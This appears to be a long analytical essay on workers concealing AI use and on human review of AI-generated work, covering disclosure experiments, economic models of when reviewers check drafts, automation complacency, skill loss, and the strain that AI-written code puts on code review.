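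Workers in the first group switched to the AI's answer in 30.5 per cent of cases. When the specialist could see them switch, workers did so in 26.2 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 per cent. They switched less often even though Almog had told everyone that the specialist was told to judge only how accurate a worker would be at the same task with the same AI help.

Almog's model of the choice has two main quantities. Let κ be the probability that the AI is right and p the worker's confidence in her own answer. To be right as often as possible, she should switch whenever p is below κ. If she expects each switch to cost her as much as a loss of λ in accuracy, she should switch only when

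p < κ − λ.

Between the two thresholds, the worker gives up accuracy to look better. Almog also had rehired workers rate one another, with pay that depended only on accuracy. They penalized three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer, so λ is a little over a third. Since κ is 0.85, a worker trying to please these raters would keep any answer she was more than about 50 per cent sure of.

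To find out what the workers feared, Almog let them choose whether their public feedback would credit them with effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. When the feedback would also mention their AI use, the share choosing confidence in their judgement more than doubled.

These workers could not hide their reliance on the AI, so some of them reduced it. An analyst whose prompts nobody logs can simply rely on AI as much as she likes and not mention it. The experiment also suggests that employers who monitor override rates may make decisions worse, because reviewers who know that a low rate looks bad may change more recommendations for show.

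Concealing AI use is still risky, since trust fell furthest in Schilke and Reimann's study when somebody else exposed it. But if exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, concealment loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below one half, and for a single letter or memo it is usually far below that. People may suspect AI use anyway, and Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2025), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, studied how suspicion alone can harm freelance writers.

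### What firms gain

If a consultancy charges by the hour and a model cuts the work on a report from 100 hours to 20, an honest invoice falls by 80%. A fixed fee avoids this, but a client who learns that the firm used AI may ask for a discount or try to use the model directly. In an earlier post, *Secret Cyborgs*, Mollick noted that individual workers have similar reasons to hide their use of AI. They could use it to "bill out more work", and reports that seem human-made lose some of their advantage once people know that AI produced them.

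A firm may also face different legal duties if it says a person made a decision than if it admits a machine did. This gives it a reason to describe the analyst's work in the third year as expert assessment supported by technology.

Some experiments suggest that disclosing AI use reduces trust. Schilke and Reimann found the same penalty for investment funds as for individuals. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, an experiment with 40 news readers, trust and subscriptions fell when an article carried a detailed account of how AI had contributed, but not when it carried a one-line notice. The result is tentative because the sample was small, but a publisher who believed it would prefer the less informative notice. That fits the near-absence of disclosure in American newspapers, although some editors may not have known that their reporters were using AI.

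The argument that concealment protects fees and legal standing relies more on reasoning about incentives than on measurement. Deloitte's report for the Australian government, which first appeared without any mention of AI, is a well-known example of undisclosed use, but it doesn't establish the motive. Firms also have reasons to advertise AI, and the same company may emphasize automation to investors and expert judgement to clients.

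### Is concealment fading?

Without the wording of WalkMe's survey questions, the fall it reports in workers passing off AI-generated work as their own is weak evidence of a change in behaviour. Its 2026 release says the share dropped from 48.7 per cent in 2025 to 32.5 per cent. But the 2025 release gives no figure for passing off work. It reports that 49 per cent had claimed not to use AI, which Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* as 48.8 per cent hiding their use. WalkMe may have asked both questions in 2025 and received almost identical answers, or it may have compared answers to different questions.

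Atlassian's survey is better evidence of openness, since it found that 94 per cent of knowledge workers use AI and nearly 80 per cent are entirely open about it with managers and peers. Yet workers who disclose their use of AI still face stigma. In spring 2026, Atlassian showed 961 office workers the same email summarising a business proposal, with or without a note that the sender had used AI. Those who saw a note were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the sender for a prominent project. Participants were more likely to recommend senders who said that AI had helped them support the team (51 per cent) than those who said it had saved them time (43 per cent), but they were most likely to recommend senders who didn't mention AI.

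Reif and colleagues' hiring task gave some reason to expect the penalty to shrink once most evaluators used AI themselves. Atlassian's results suggest that evaluators' own use is not enough. The penalty for seeming lazy almost disappeared, but only among evaluators who said their workplace celebrates AI. Atlassian didn't assign people to workplaces, so those evaluators may differ from the rest in other ways, and many may work in technology.

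Workers whose employer orders them to use AI no longer have to fear breaking a ban, but they can still fear losing their jobs. In an interview for *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026), WalkMe's chief executive, Dan Adika, gave the example of a manager who could shrink a team from ten people to three with a system that learns from employees' expertise. A worker in that team has little reason to hide that she uses AI, since everyone does, but good reason to hide how much of her job it can do. In WalkMe's 2026 survey, 51 per cent of workers said that AI had led their manager or team to expect more output in the same time.

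Mandates also encourage workers to exaggerate their skill with AI, as a third of those in that survey had done. American office workers have probably become less likely to hide that they use AI at all, but the evidence for a trend is thin and is little guide to other countries.

### Open about AI, silent about checking

A worker can be open about using AI and still conceal that nobody checked the result. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 66 per cent of employees who use AI had at some time relied on its output without evaluating it, and 72 per cent had put less effort into their work because they could rely on it. They admitted this anonymously to researchers, but may not have told the people who received the work.

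In her third year, the analyst could tell everyone that she uses AI, and her manager, who bought the system, would not mind. It would be riskier to tell them that she approves most drafts unread, because review is the only part of the assessment the company still pays her to do. The workers in Almog's experiment worried that switching answers made them look unsure of their own judgement. Admitting that she had not used her judgement at all would presumably harm her more, even in an office that celebrates AI.

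Her manager may prefer not to hear that she is not really reviewing the drafts. Once the company knows this, it has to give her fewer drafts, stop telling clients that an analyst assesses each building, or knowingly mislead them.

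## When does it pay a reviewer to approve without checking?

An analyst who receives sixty drafts a day and approves most of them unread may be responding sensibly to her workload and pay. If the drafts are nearly always right and missing an error would have little consequence for her, each check takes minutes and rarely finds anything. Economists described this behaviour in human hierarchies long before AI systems wrote drafts, and their models help to explain when people stop using their power to reject work.

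### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior can always overrule her subordinate, but she has reason to do so only if she knows enough to see a better option. Otherwise, her best choice is to approve, because his proposal probably suits her reasonably well, while some of the alternatives would be very bad and she can't tell which. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority, even though nobody has broken a rule.

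How much the superior learns depends on what the knowledge is worth to her. Say that her best project is worth B and that the subordinate's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how well their interests agree. He finds a project to propose with probability e. If she is informed she gets B, and if she isn't she gets αB whenever he has a proposal, or αeB on average. Being informed therefore gains her

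(1 − αe)B,

and she puts effort into learning until a little more would cost her more than it gains. Suppose the subordinate is an AI system. An early version that produces a usable draft half the time (e = 0.5), with α at 0.6, leaves her with 70 per cent of B to gain from studying the file herself. A later version that always produces a draft, with α at 0.95, leaves her with 5 per cent.

The model also covers overload. If a superior has several subordinates and her burden depends on her total effort, more proposals don't give her a reason to work harder overall, so each gets less of her attention. If an AI system drafts equally well however busy she is, doubling the number of drafts halves the chance that she is informed about any one of them. Urgency has a similar effect, because a superior who loses money while a decision waits will investigate briefly or not at all. Aghion and Tirole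 remark that company directors who first get involved when the annual report arrives usually have to rubber-stamp it. The analyst is in much the same position when a file first reaches her with a finished draft attached.

One of their results doesn't carry over to AI. They find that a firm should overload its managers somewhat, because subordinates look harder for good projects when the boss is too busy to overrule them. A boss who promised to take time off instead would do even better if her subordinates believed her, but they wouldn't. A language model doesn't read the surveyor's report more carefully when the analyst stops overruling it. If the insurance company overloads the analyst, it therefore loses control, as any employer would, but gets no extra initiative in return.

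In a set of slides titled *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Gans asked, under the heading "Inattention and Real Machine Authority", what happens if a person's judgement gets worse as she monitors more kinds of situation. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), modelled an employer who can give the final decision to a person or to an AI system. The AI's choices fit the employer's interests better, but the employer may also need the person to put effort into learning which choice is best. An employer who wants that effort is more likely to leave the decision with the person, to invest less in making the AI reliable, and to accept an AI that may be biased. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does parts of their jobs.

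It may seem odd that an employer would deliberately settle for a less reliable system, but a simple calculation shows how that can happen.

### When a check is worth its cost

A reviewer who weighs only her own gains and losses will check a draft when

p × d × ℓ > c.

Here p is the probability that the draft contains an error, d is the probability that a check finds the error, ℓ is the reviewer's own loss from a missed error, and c is the burden the check places on her.

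Suppose a check takes the analyst eight minutes, which she values at $10, and finds 80 per cent of errors. A missed error costs the company $10,000 on average and costs her $500, perhaps because she has a one-in-twenty chance of losing a $10,000 bonus over it. If p is the chance that a draft contains an error, she will check when p × 0.8 × $500 is more than $10, that is, when p is above 2.5 per cent. The company would want her to check whenever p is above 0.125 per cent. When p is between those two rates, she approves drafts without reading them, even though the company would benefit from paying her to check.

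If an AI system makes errors in 3 per cent of drafts, the analyst checks every draft. She misses one error in five, so 0.6 per cent of drafts still contain errors. These cost the company an average of $60 a case, plus $10 for the check. If the system makes errors in only 2 per cent of drafts, she stops checking and every error gets through, at an average cost of $200 a case.

| AI's error rate | What the analyst does | Cost per case | Cost per case if she always checked |
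|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Checks | $70 | $70 |
| 2% | Approves unread | $200 | $50 |
| 1% | Approves unread | $100 | $30 |
| 0.7% | Approves unread | $70 | $24 |
| 0.1% | Approves unread | $10 | $12 |

The company would have to cut the better system's error rate to 0.7 per cent before it cost as little as the worse one. Improving the system can raise costs here only because the analyst has less at stake than the company. If L is the company's loss from a missed error, the cost per case jumps by c(L/ℓ − 1), or $190 with these numbers, when she stops checking. If she bore the whole loss herself, there would be no jump, and a better system would never cost more.

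The company could therefore remedy this without buying worse software. If it raised her own expected loss, ℓ, from $500 to a little over $625, she would check the 2 per cent system and the company's costs would fall to $50 a case. Liability rules and professional discipline can also change ℓ. Making checks quicker would help too, since halving c halves the error rate at which she stops checking.

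All of this is an illustration with invented numbers, and it relies on several assumptions:

- The analyst knows the error rate and cares only about the money. Pride in her work would make her check more, and boredom would make her check less.
- Every error costs the same, and no draft looks riskier than another. In practice she could read the warehouse by the river and skip the office block on the hill.
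- She either checks a draft fully or not at all, and always checks if it pays. People who intend to check can still miss things because their attention drifts, which is a matter for psychology.
- A check never turns a correct draft into a wrong one.

The assumption that she knows the error rate is particularly doubtful, because she learns it mainly by checking. If she stops checking when the rate is 2 per cent and an update later raises it to 6 per cent, under the rule she should start checking again, but she has no way of noticing the rise until claims come in.

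### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tests whether people work less hard when their AI is better. Its model is a version of the checking rule. A recruiter can spend effort C to be certain of judging a candidate correctly, and a correct judgement is worth 1. She makes the effort only if her chance of being wrong when she follows the AI is greater than C. If C is 0.1 and a good AI leaves her 92 per cent sure, she follows it and is wrong 8 per cent of the time. If a worse AI leaves her 85 per cent sure, she does the work herself and is always right. In this model, accuracy is perfect when the AI is useless or flawless, and lower when the AI is good enough to follow but still makes mistakes.

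For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters from an online freelancing platform at their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each assessed 44 applications for a software engineering job and had to pick the candidates whose mathematical ability was above a threshold. He had built the applications from an OECD survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew the right answers.

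He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, a "good" one that was right about 85 per cent of the time, a "bad" one that was right about 75 per cent of the time, or none, and told them roughly how accurate theirs was. They assessed four applications without AI and eight with it, getting feedback after each. The main test was the remaining 32, which they assessed without feedback. After dropping 19 people who failed an attention check, he had 5,184 assessments to analyse.

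The table gives the averages for recruiters without AI, and adds the estimated effect of each AI to them.

| AI | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| Bad (75% accurate) | 53% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| Good (85% accurate) | 74% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the good AI followed it much more often than those with the bad AI, and spent about eleven seconds less on each application. The difference in time is statistically strong, although the two groups hardly differed in how often they clicked to open parts of an application. Compared with recruiters who had no AI, those with the good AI spent about as long on each application, and those with the bad AI spent ten seconds longer. The paper's title suggests that good AI made people inattentive, but the experiment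 is better evidence that people work harder when they distrust an AI.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Dell'Acqua reports that recruiters with the bad AI were more accurate than those with the good one, but on right-or-wrong decisions the difference was one percentage point and could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference was larger on a ten-point scale that also reflected recruiters' confidence (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with further controls).

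Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. He also points out that the instructions differed in their wording as well as their percentages. They said the good AI had been performing "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the bad one had been performing "well" and made "some", so the wording may have affected the recruiters more than the numbers did. If so, an employer could perhaps keep reviewers alert by describing a good system more modestly.

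Collins draws a different lesson from the accuracy figures. The good AI was right 85 per cent of the time, but recruiters who had it were right only 74 per cent of the time, so the firm would have done better without them. They must have replaced correct recommendations with wrong ones more often than they replaced wrong ones with correct ones. Recruiters with the perfect AI still overrode about one recommendation in seven, even though the instructions described it as right in more than 99 per cent of cases. Those who said they had considerable experience gained less from it than the others (11 percentage points against 17), and Dell'Acqua found them more inclined to depart from the AI's advice.

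This is a serious problem for the assumption that checking never spoils a correct draft. If f is the chance that a check does so, and a spoiled draft costs as much as a missed error, the reviewer should check only when

p × d × ℓ > c + (1 − p) × f × ℓ.

If the analyst spoils one correct draft in a hundred, the error rate below which the company would want her to stop checking rises from 0.125 per cent to about 1.4 per cent. Her own stopping point rises from 2.5 to 3.7 per cent, so she would leave the 3 per cent system unchecked as well, and the better system would be cheaper after all. An employer therefore has to find out how often its reviewers make good work worse before it can tell whether more checking would save money.

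The insurance analyst may be a better checker than the recruiters. They had about twenty seconds to guess a test score from a short application, and without help they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. She can look up whether the building had a fire. The recruiters also had little at stake. If the $20 bonus was spread evenly over the 32 applications that counted, each wrong answer cost them about 60 cents.

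### Cheap work and costly checks

The stakes can differ in the same way between a company and everyone else. Suppose the insurer loses $10,000 on a flooded warehouse and the bank that lent against it loses another $30,000. Counting both losses, a $10 check is worthwhile if the error rate is above about 0.03 per cent, but the insurer has no reason to pay for one unless the rate is above 0.125 per cent.

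Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on this kind of problem. In their model, more computing power and more accumulated knowledge make it ever cheaper to automate a task. The cost of having a person verify the result is

w × t / S,

where t is how long it takes for the truth about the outcome to come out, S is the reviewer's experience, and w is her pay. A programmer learns of some mistakes in milliseconds, when the code fails to compile. A venture capitalist may wait years to find out whether an investment was a mistake, and an insurer may have to wait for a flood. Experience helps because an expert can foresee an outcome without waiting for it, but experts also cost more. A reviewer with twice the experience and three times the pay makes verification half as expensive again.

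A firm will automate a task when the machine costs less than the worker, whether or not anybody can afford to check the output. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". A firm spends less on verification when it has to pay for less of the damage from bad output, and it spends the minimum when it pays for almost none. It also spends less when its AI systems are better behaved, just as the analyst checks less when the drafts improve. Catalini and colleagues conclude that human verification will become the main limit on how much value the economy gets from AI.

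That conclusion depends on AI being unable to take over verification, which is partly true by definition. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a program either passes a test or doesn't, they count it as execution, which machines can do. What they still call verification is work that machines can't yet do, so of course it is scarce. The important question is how much of that work will remain, and their own model gives reasons to expect less over time, because experts who verify AI output produce data that can train systems to do the verifying. They also expect AI tools to help experts check more work in less time.

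Their main argument against letting AI verify AI is that similar systems make similar mistakes, so a second system would approve many of the first one's errors and give false confidence. Suppose the company in the insurance example adds an AI checker to the system that has a 3 per cent error rate. The checker costs ten cents a draft. It catches none of the errors caused by a blind spot both systems share, and 80 per cent of the rest.

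If they share no blind spots, 0.6 per cent of drafts still contain errors. That is below the analyst's stopping point of 2.5 per cent, so she stops checking, and the cost is about $60 a case, compared with $70 when she checked alone. If half the errors come from shared blind spots, 1.8 per cent of drafts still contain errors. She stops in this case too, and the cost rises to about $180. With these numbers, replacing her with the machine saves money only if shared blind spots account for less than about 4 per cent of errors. Even when half the errors are shared, the machine would still be useful if the company could get her to go on checking what it lets through. If she still caught 80 per cent of the errors, the cost would be about $46, lower than with either checker alone.

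Measuring how many errors two systems share requires cases with known answers. Software developers can often get these quickly by running the code, so they can measure how good an AI checker is and replace it if it misses too much. In such work, verification may not stay scarce for long. The insurer would have to wait years for enough floods to test its two systems, and by then it would probably have replaced both.

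## What happens to attention and skill when the job is to supervise?

Even when a check is worth doing, a reviewer can intend to do it, believe she is doing it, and still miss the error. She may also have lost the knowledge needed to recognise it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why we should expect both problems wherever people supervise machines, and most later research on the subject tests some part of that explanation.

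### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about process industries, where operators regulate production from a control room. She argued that automating a plant can worsen the problems with its human operators.

1. Designers regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator keeps an arbitrary collection of tasks that they couldn't work out how to automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over if it fails.
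2. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. When an experienced operator changes the level of a process, the output moves smoothly to the new value, while a beginner's output swings back and forth around it. After enough time spent only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner.
3. An operator usually has to take over because something has gone wrong. That calls for more skill than normal running does, from somebody who now has less.
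4. The operator also needs a picture of what the process is doing at that moment. Operators who run a plant by hand may come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build one up. Somebody who has to act suddenly must do without it.
5. Watching is hard too. Bainbridge cites studies of vigilance, going back to Mackworth in 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. An alarm can watch instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.
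6. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator. It works faster and takes more into account, so the operator can't follow each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how the operator should know which ones to accept.

She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

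Much of this applies to the insurance analyst in her third year, but two steps need adjusting. A warehouse assessment is less urgent than a failing reactor, so the analyst could rebuild her picture of the building by reading the file, but her queue leaves her too little time. The sixth step depends on why the company bought the system. If the company bought it only because it was cheaper, her judgement may still be the best standard available. If it assesses buildings better than she does, she may end up like Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who had a good AI and did worse than the AI would have done alone.

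Bainbridge made two other observations that also apply to professional work. When monitoring replaces a skilled job, workers may insist on high pay as the last symbol of a status that the work no longer justifies. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". When a language model puts a wrong premium into a well-written letter, the quality of the writing makes the error harder to notice.

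Three decades later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three fields and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

### Experiments with simulated aircraft

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how an automated system's reliability affects how well people monitor it. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel, while an automated routine looked for malfunctions and they watched for any it missed. For some people, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, and for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability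 were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine varied.

The constant condition included a routine that was poor throughout, so the quality of the automation may matter less than whether it changes while people are using it. In the same research, people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the routine was. The sessions lasted only half an hour, so this doesn't contradict Bainbridge's point about vigilance, but it does suggest that the trouble came from dividing attention between tasks. The analyst, with fifty-nine other drafts waiting, is closer to the people with three tasks than to those with one.

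Automation bias can lead to what researchers call omission and commission errors. The analyst would make an omission error if she overlooked a fire because the draft doesn't mention it, and a commission error if she approved a low premium with a flood map in front of her that showed a high risk. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people with and without an automated aid in an experiment described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). In the experiment, 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, and half of them had the aid. Those who relied only on their instruments responded correctly far more often. The volunteers were not trained pilots, but the result is worrying because it suggests that an imperfect aid can leave people worse at noticing problems than no aid.

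A person can also keep looking and still understand less. In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied situation awareness, which is the perception and understanding of relevant facts in one's surroundings. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions in a specialised field. When the program failed, people with low awareness took longer to decide what to do. People lost less awareness if they kept more control over the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the loss most likely came from processing information passively instead of actively. If they are right, two analysts who each spend eight minutes on the same file will learn different things about the building when one has to work out a premium and the other only has to agree with one.

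### How much monitoring is enough?

Neville Moray, a human-factors researcher, objected to research on complacency. He argued that an operator with several tasks can't watch all of them constantly and has to check each one from time to time. Less monitoring is complacency only if it falls below the optimal rate, and an operator who monitors at that rate will still miss some failures.

An invented example makes this more precise. Say that an operator looks at an automated system n times an hour at even intervals, and each look costs k because it takes her away from other work. The system fails f times an hour on average, and a failure costs D for each hour that it goes unnoticed. On average a failure goes unnoticed for half the interval between looks, or 1/(2n) hours, so her total cost per hour is

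kn + fD/(2n),

which is lowest when n = √(fD/(2k)).

If a look costs $1, an unnoticed failure costs $8,000 an hour and the system fails once every ten hours, the operator should look 20 times an hour. If failures become four times rarer, she should look only ten times an hour, even though a failure will then go unnoticed for three minutes on average instead of a minute and a half. A supervisor might see her checking half as often and call her complacent, when she has adjusted correctly.

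*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best pattern of looking for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. Unlike in the simple formula, this pattern does not depend on how reliable the automation is. Applying the model to data from an earlier experiment gives mixed evidence of complacency. People with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently, as one would expect if they were complacent. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should get worse as people grow used to a reliable system.

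The experiments with simulated aircraft answer Moray's objection to different degrees. Parasuraman and colleagues showed that detection got worse, but that alone can't establish that people looked less often than they should have. Skitka's result is harder to explain away, because people who did the same job without the aid did much better. One could still ask whether the aid freed its users to do something more useful. Moray's objection hardly applies to Endsley and Kiris's result, which concerns how quickly people decide once the system has failed. Someone who had monitored at the ideal rate could still be slow to recover.

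### Defects that pass the tests

In programming, researchers can plant an error in plausible work and know for certain whether the reviewer fixed it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) did this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 people aged 19 to 35 who knew at least basic Python. Each person completed two rounds of three short tasks with an AI coding agent, which wrote a function for each task and put it directly into their file. In each round, one function was correct. Another had a visible defect, which made automatic tests fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. The third had a silent defect, which passed the tests but broke one of the requirements.

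The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality. Before handing over the code, participants could read it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. One task required a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this error. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero.

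Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39 per cent). In 34 of the other 43 cases (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect. In the first round, for example, their confidence averaged 4.30 for fixed defects and 4.12 for the others.

This was rarely because they hadn't checked at all. Dissanayake and colleagues used participants' messages, tests and edits to trace how far each attempt got.

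| Stage reached | Silent-defect tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without such targeted testing. The most common failure came early, when participants checked something but not anything relevant to the defect. In 23 tasks, they made only general checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its own work. In five others, they had output that exposed the defect but didn't realize what it meant. One participant who did well noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the function ignored capital letters, tested that, and found that the code failed.

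Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair, so the gap overstates how much longer successful reviewers spent looking. They also spent more of their time not typing (62 per cent against 43 per cent), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and measures such as heart rate did not reliably predict who would succeed.

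After the first round, the researchers showed participants which of their three solutions were wrong. In the second round, participants fixed 51 per cent of the silent defects, up from 28 per cent. They checked about as often as before, but their tests were more relevant and they understood the results better. Practice may explain part of the gain. Despite the feedback, participants' confidence in their answers barely changed.

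Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50 per cent) when the defect came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9 per cent) when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure may briefly make people more alert and that one success may be enough to undo the effect.

That explanation is appealing and matches what one person told Dissanayake and colleagues in earlier interviews, that finding an invented citation "snapped me out of it". But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and the overall figures show no benefit from having seen a failure. Participants fixed 39 per cent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40 per cent of those that came after it. (The counts for the two orders actually add up to 13 of 35, or 37 per cent, so the researchers seem to have counted one task differently.)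 If alertness simply wore off after a correct task, participants should have gone back to fixing about 39 per cent. A fall to 9 per cent would mean that a failure followed by a success leaves people much less careful than at the start, which seems unlikely. The silent defect always came last in the round for those six people, so tiredness could account for some of the difference, as could chance. The researchers themselves call the result suggestive.

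The 39 per cent figure is not a general rate at which programmers catch errors either, because the rate ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, and the tasks were much smaller than ordinary software projects. Four of the six functions were defective at first, a far higher proportion than most reviewers would see at work. Reviewers might well be less suspicious when errors are rarer, though those who know a project well might also notice errors that a stranger would miss.

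Moray's objection applies to some of this. One participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that more effort didn't seem necessary, so a quick look may have been sensible. But somebody who knowingly saves effort on checking should be less sure of the result, and most of these participants were confident when they were wrong. The objection also doesn't apply to the five cases in which people had already done the right test and misread it. The study's strongest evidence is therefore about misplaced confidence, and it can't establish that people checked too little.

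Many users of AI agents also have to approve each step while the agent works. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which, after a long series of requests, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. They add that companies commonly train language models on human feedback, so if overseers have become less able to judge the output, training could reinforce the mistakes they let through.

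### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

An inattentive reviewer may recover when something goes wrong if she still knows how to do the work. The programmers' results suggest how much this skill matters. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent. With only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, the exact figures mean little, but the pattern is what one would expect. Experience of using AI agents made no detectable difference to how many defects people fixed.

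*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) examines the effects on experts over a longer period. The researchers spent a year following the introduction of an AI system for planning radiation treatment, which must deliver enough radiation to a tumour while sparing the healthy tissue around it. The system drafts a dose plan, which clinicians review and adjust. The study involved 42 people, including 15 radiation oncologists and 12 medical physicists, at a hospital group with five sites. It used interviews, workshops and 52 sessions in which participants thought aloud.

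The system was a success by the hospital's usual measures. Planning took 15 per cent less time, the planned doses improved, and clinicians said they felt more confident. But after a few months, some of them began to describe their judgement getting worse. One specialist said "My intuition is rusting" and admitted to approving plans too quickly. Another accepted suggestions without knowing why the system had made them. Ehsan and colleagues call this gradual dulling of judgement "intuition rust", and describe its early effects as asymptomatic because measures of speed and quality don't detect them. They report that clinicians' manual skills later declined.

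The clinicians' remarks are important because experienced people rarely have much reason to tell researchers that they are getting worse. The study is good evidence that experts notice themselves relying on AI and worry about it. It is weaker evidence of how much skill they lose, because it is qualitative and doesn't show how much worse their plans would have been if the hospital had switched the system off. That would be difficult to measure in this field, where several quite different plans for one patient may all be valid. The researchers also changed the system during the year, at the clinicians' request, adding a display of who had made earlier decisions and why. Ehsan and colleagues cite research finding that endoscopists, the doctors who examine the digestive tract with a camera, are getting worse at their work without AI assistance.

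All of these people had skills to lose, but Bainbridge was already worried about later operators who might never acquire them. She wrote that the first automated plants were relying on former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills. She thought such knowledge develops only through use and feedback on whether one's decisions worked. Trainees taught in a classroom without practice would not really understand the facts they learned and would soon forget them.

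Mitchell and colleagues make a similar point about AI agents, whose users may never develop the basic skills they would need to become experts. Experienced people can also lack the skills they need when they work outside their own field, as when a programmer has an agent write code in an unfamiliar language. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* understood what the code should produce but not everything in it, and accepted it after running the tests. Dissanayake and colleagues report that less experienced participants weren't correspondingly less confident. An agent can let people produce work they can't judge, without their realizing that they have gone beyond what they know.

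The two problems call for different evidence. The company could check whether the analyst has lost her skill by comparing the premiums she sets without help today with the ones she set in her first year. It can't do that for a colleague who joined in the third year and has never assessed a building without a draft. Her performance may be steady, and her manager may see nothing wrong. The company would have to compare her with people who learned the job without AI, and each year it will have fewer of them.

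## What happens when machines produce more than people can read?

The analyst's queue is long, but a conscientious person could still read a two-page letter in eight minutes. In software, AI systems now produce so much that even a skilled and willing reviewer can fall behind. Software also has the best records. A programmer who wants to change shared code submits a "pull request", a set of changes that colleagues can read, comment on and approve before somebody merges it. The system stores the date and author of each step, so researchers can see what happened to review as AI began to write most of the code. Software companies don't usually hide that AI writes their code, and some boast about it, but it is much harder for an outsider to tell whether anybody has read the code.

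### What the laboratories report

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company was merging in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites similar claims from other companies. Google's chief executive said that AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code, with engineers approving it, and an OpenAI executive gave a figure of 80 per cent.

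In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. But reviewers still have to read those lines. If an engineer spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 and everyone now writes eight times as much, reading it equally carefully would take her whole working day.

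The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has already become the constraint at Anthropic, which compares the situation to Amdahl's law. This is a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If review takes up a fraction r of the time and the rest becomes k times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / (r + (1 − r)/k)

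times faster. Suppose a feature takes four days to write and one to review, so r is 0.2. Writing it eight times faster cuts the total from five days to one and a half, which is a little over three times as fast. Even instant writing would only make the process five times as fast. A company that wants to go faster than that has to spend less time on review.

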